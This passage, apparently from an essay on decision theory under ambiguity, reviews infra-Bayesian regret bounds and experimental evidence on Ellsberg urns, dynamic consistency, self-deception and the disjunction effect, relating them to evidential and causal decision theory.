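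Kosoy's example is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but they choose between the beach and the cinema for unpredictable reasons, which may include the lights. The city can learn the average number of trips, but its uncertainty about how they split between the roads to the two destinations remains Knightian. The regret of Kosoy's algorithm, measured against the best settings for the worst admissible split, grows roughly as the square root of the number of days.

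Such a learner can be less passive than Aryal and colleagues' agent was with the two ranges. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) notes that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that low regret on all of them means earning about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the class also contained the true hypothesis that the first arm always gives an average reward of at least 0.6, a learner with low regret would have to earn close to 0.6.

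Appel and Kosoy give a general method for bounding regret in this framework and apply it to two cases:

- For robust linear bandits, a class that includes the traffic example, regret grows roughly as the square root of T. It is proportional to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, where Kosoy's earlier bound used the square of that number.
- For problems divided into episodes, in which the agent moves between a finite number of observed states, regret grows roughly as H√(S³AT), with H steps per episode, S states, A acts and T episodes. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

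They chose the guaranteed value as the benchmark partly because, in some problems of the second kind, regret against the best act in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

Neither bound comes with a fast algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak have since found one for a special case of the linear problem. Its regret again grows roughly as the square root of T, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. They also prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve them efficiently in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

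How well these bounds apply to problems with a Predictor depends on what counts as an act. Appel and Kosoy's general framework allows an act to be a whole policy for one episode, so a hypothesis can assign equal chances of $10,000 and −$100 to a policy of paying in counterfactual mugging. Their bound for problems with states uses hypotheses that depend only on the current state and act. The reward on heads then can't depend on what the agent would do on tails, so a true hypothesis has to allow both $0 and $10,000 on heads. Under that hypothesis, paying guarantees an average of −$50 and refusing guarantees $0, so a learner that refuses in every episode has no regret.

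## Whether people treat nature as an opponent or their choices as shaping the past

In experiments with Ellsberg's urns, many people prefer known odds, as the worst-case rule predicts. But they may simply suspect that the urn was filled to make them lose, since whoever filled it usually also pays the winnings. Ellsberg asked his readers to imagine that whoever offered the bets knew no more about the urn than they did. Dominiak and Duersch know of no experiment that fully meets this condition.

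### Friendly and hostile urns

To test whether the motives of whoever fills an urn matter, Dominiak and Duersch had 104 people in Heidelberg bet on draws from urns of 30 balls. Ten balls were red and the other 20 were black or yellow in an unknown mix. Each person chose between red and black for one draw, and between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" for another. A winning bet paid €4.

Someone who bets on red and then on "black or yellow" relies only on known odds, so they win 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 bet on average, whatever the mix. Someone who favours black in both choices wins b + 2/3 bets on average, where b is the share of black balls. That average ranges from 2/3, if a hostile filler uses no black balls, to 4/3, if a friendly one makes every non-red ball black.

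| Who filled the urn | What the filler earned | Bettors | Chose known odds both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | The same as the bettor | 31 | 22.6% |
| Another participant | €12 minus the bettor's winnings | 33 | 48.5% |
| The experimenters | Not specified | 40 | 57.5% |

All three groups had the same information about the mix, so an agent with a fixed credal set would have bet the same way in each. The friendly group's betting differed significantly from that of the hostile and standard groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Dominiak and Duersch conclude that people see the standard experiment as a game against the experimenter.

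The last step is weaker than the first, because groups of 33 and 40 are too small to show that two rates are equal. The friendly filler also did more than remove a threat. By offering a chance of 4/3 wins, it gave people a new reason to bet on one colour, so the drop to 22.6% doesn't measure how much of the usual caution comes from suspicion. (The attempts to coordinate mostly failed, because bettors and fillers had no way to agree on a colour.)

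The explanation also requires people to treat the two bets as one problem. *Randomize at your own Risk*, which tested this separately, suggests that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects did so and the rest considered each choice on its own. Of those who faced a hostile filler, 45.5% still bet on a single unknown colour, so Dominiak and Duersch accept that some people ignore the filler.

A defender of the worst-case rule could say that people use a different credal set when the person filling the urn is friendly. Dominiak and Duersch answer that a theory that allows a new set for every result predicts nothing. They also report that Kühberger and Perner found a broadly similar pattern in 2003 after asking people to imagine a game with a two-colour urn, played either with or against the person who filled it.

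### Removing the opponent

If people avoid the urn because the person who filled it is hostile or knows more than they do, they should stop avoiding it when no such person exists. In *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, Chen (2024) had participants in Zurich fill one another's urns. Each participant sent one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to all the others, and this did not affect the sender's earnings. Participants could then bet on a fair coin or on a symbol.

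In the first version, with 418 participants, a bet on a symbol won if most of the other participants had sent that symbol. People stated how much they valued each bet and received the one they valued most. They preferred betting on the symbols to betting on the coin in 14 of 16 sessions. In a second version, participants chose a bet directly, and a random draw from the symbols others had sent decided the result. They again leaned towards the symbols.

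People could prefer betting on a symbol to betting on the coin without liking unknown odds. One of the two symbols always has at least an even chance, so anyone who thinks they can guess the more popular one has a reason to bet on it instead of the coin. In the first version, sending a symbol made people about 48 percentage points more likely to bet on it. Chen suggests that they may have assumed others were like them, and that this confidence outweighed a small dislike of unknown odds.

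Other results suggest that people stay cautious even without an opponent. According to Chen, Oechssler and Roomets (2015) filled an urn based on how balls fell through a box of nails, which volunteers had hammered in without knowing the purpose. Most subjects still avoided the urn, in about the usual proportion. Chen suspects that the instructions put them off by stressing that the urn's contents were meant to be unpredictable.

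*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023) is harder to explain by suspicion. In a representative sample of 708 Americans, 55% preferred a known bet to an ambiguous one that always had the better chance of winning. A bet on two balls can have this property. Suppose someone draws twice from an urn of red and blue balls, putting the first ball back, and pays if the colours match. With a share r of red balls, the chance of winning is

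r² + (1 − r)²

The chance of winning is lowest, at one half, when the urn is evenly mixed. Someone filling the urn to make the bettor lose could not reduce it further, so the worst-case rule would choose this bet over any bet with known odds below even. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* reports that misunderstanding was not the main cause and concludes that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake.

Suspicion of whoever fills the urn thus seems to explain some, but not all, of the preference for known odds. It is hard to say how much, partly because researchers have no uniform method for making an Ellsberg urn, as *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?* (Li, Fairley and Fenneman, 2024) points out.

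### Plans that people abandon

An agent who reapplies the worst-case rule after partial news may drop a plan it made earlier. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, tested whether people do the same, with 157 subjects in Rotterdam. A bag held 100 odd-numbered cards and 100 even-numbered ones. Each hundred contained 33 red cards, M blue ones and 67 − M yellow ones, with M unknown. Before the result of the draw was known, subjects named one colour for an odd card and one for an even card, and a match paid €10. Two of their options were:

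Red for both = 66/200 = 33%

Blue for odd, yellow for even = (M + 67 − M)/200 = 33.5%

In the second option M cancels out, as the urn's composition does in Raiffa's coin plan. Subjects then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose again. After "odd", red has a 33% chance of winning and blue has an M% chance, which could be as low as 1%. Someone who applies the worst-case rule to the odd cards alone switches to red. An infra-Bayesian agent would keep blue, because its offset still includes what yellow would have won on the even cards.

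In two earlier choices, 51 subjects had shown ambiguity aversion. Of these, 22 picked a combination in which M cancels out. After the news, 17 of the 22 switched to red and only four kept to their plan. Among ambiguity-neutral subjects who had picked such a combination, two (10%) switched to red.

Of all 51 subjects, 47% broke dynamic consistency, while only 26% broke consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The gap would be wider without the people who chose red for both parities at the start. They count as consistent because they had no plan to abandon, although their option was slightly worse than the alternative. Excluding them, only 17.6% of the ambiguity-averse subjects were consistent. An earlier experiment by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort, in which people only imagined the news, found 14.5%.

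The better combination was worth only five cents more on average, so some people may not have bothered to work it out. Bleichrodt and colleagues also didn't tell subjects that they would choose a second time, so those who switched could use Hill's defence that their first answer wasn't a plan.

Georgalos (2020), in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, published the following year in *Games and Economic Behavior*, did warn people that news was coming. In each of 60 problems, 58 subjects divided tokens among three colours. A transparent machine kept 20 coloured balls in constant motion, so people could see every colour but could hardly count the balls. A computer then ruled out one colour, such as blue. Any tokens on blue were lost, and the subject could redistribute the rest. Georgalos fitted four models to each person's choices:

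| Type | Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Uses a single distribution and ordinary conditioning | 48% |
| Sophisticated | Foresees a change of mind and allows for it | 31% |
| Naive | Changes course without foreseeing it | 16% |
| Resolute | Is sensitive to ambiguity but keeps to the plan | 5% |

Only about three subjects were resolute. The share of subjects assigned to each type depends on the statistical threshold, and with a looser threshold the expected-utility share falls to 40%. The shares also depend on the model of ambiguity, which here mixed the worst case with the best. The news subjects received came from simulated draws. But the small number of resolute subjects fits what happened in Rotterdam, and the sophisticated subjects resemble the consistent planners in Siniscalchi's theory.

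In contrast, *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* reports that a significant proportion of its participants showed no dynamic inconsistency. Much of the disagreement is about how to label sophisticated people. The paper counts them as consistent, whereas Georgalos says they knowingly violate dynamic consistency.

### Holding out for a healthy heart

None of these experiments tests whether people act as though a choice could affect a settled fact. Quattrone and Tversky tested this in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984) with 38 undergraduates who believed they were in a study of athletics. Each held a forearm in cold water, exercised, and then held the forearm in cold water again. Between the two immersions, some heard that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and others heard that a shorter time was. The subjects' tolerance shifted in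 the direction they had heard was healthy.

As in Nozick's Academic Disease, the act is a sign of health but doesn't cause it. A simple version of EDT would recommend producing the healthy-looking result, but the tickle defence applies here, because the result is no evidence of health to someone who knows they are producing it on purpose. The subjects could take it as good news only if they didn't notice they were doing this.

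A later paper, *Effort denial in self-deception*, proposes that people manage this by dividing their belief between two explanations of an act, that they chose it freely and that something outside their control produced it. In its first experiment, women changed their tolerance of pain in the direction that promised good skin in later life, while their reports of effort indicated the opposite. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) describes the same move in terms of causal reasoning. A person intervenes but treats the act as merely observed. In Pearl's terms, they reason as if they had seen X = x when they had performed do(X = x). Sloman and colleagues used a dot-tracking task to test whether this requires a situation vague enough to allow both readings.

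Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe an influential rival view on which no part of the mind deceives another, and such cases are only biased judgements driven by what people want to believe. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, thinks that comparing self-deception to deceiving someone else has created needless puzzles, and he lists Quattrone and Tversky's paper among those guided by that comparison. Expectation could also play a part, since someone who already believes their heart is healthy may find the cold easier or harder to bear because they expect to.

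### Cooperating before the other player's move is known

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or compete. Each does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found that many subjects competed when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Shafir and Tversky interpret Newcomb's problem the same way. A person might take both boxes if they knew whether the opaque one was full or empty, but take only the opaque one if they didn't know.

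This pattern conflicts with the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would prefer an option whether or not an event has occurred should prefer it before finding out. But EDT can produce the same pattern. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player $3 and mutual competition $1, while a player who competes against a cooperator gets $5 and leaves the other with nothing. If s is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, then:

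V(cooperate) = 3 × s

V(compete) = 1 × s + 5 × (1 − s) = 5 − 4s

Cooperating is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. Once a player knows the other player's move, their own choice is no longer evidence about it, so EDT recommends competing.

The same researchers also offered an explanation that doesn't involve reasoning about evidence. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* suggests that people often fail to think through each possible outcome and so lack a clear reason to act. A student might want a holiday to celebrate passing an exam, or to recover from failing it, and still not book one before the result is out. If people behave this way even when their choice is no evidence about the unknown fact, as the student's decision to wait is no evidence of a pass or a fail, then cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show that they think they can influence the other player.

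An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying how similar the players are. Evidential reasoners should cooperate more with someone who usually chooses as they do than with a stranger whose choices are unrelated to theirs. People who haven't thought through the outcomes should show a smaller difference.

### From common choices to right ones

Stanovich and West (1999) note that people's reasoning often departs from models of optimal choice. Showing whether the people or the model are at fault takes a further argument. Causalists and evidentialists can both accept every result that Shafir and Tversky report and still interpret the results differently. A causalist will say that subjects who cooperate only under uncertainty have made a mistake, while an evidentialist will reject the sure-thing principle here for the same reason they reject the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem.

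The number of people who share a preference doesn't settle whether it is a mistake, even when they have had time to reflect. According to Chen, 80% of subjects in hypothetical versions of Ellsberg's problem still preferred known odds after hearing the case against that preference. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but people can persist in a mistake after hearing an argument against it, and the argument itself may be wrong.

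Experiments can test the factual assumptions behind a choice. In one of Chen's sessions, 13 people sent one symbol and 15 sent the other, so two participants picked at random would have sent the same symbol only about 48% of the time. Anyone in that session who treated their own choice as a good guide to everyone else's was wrong, and a follower of EDT who knew the match rate would have stopped treating their choice that way. But even a match rate of 90% would not have persuaded a causalist to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.
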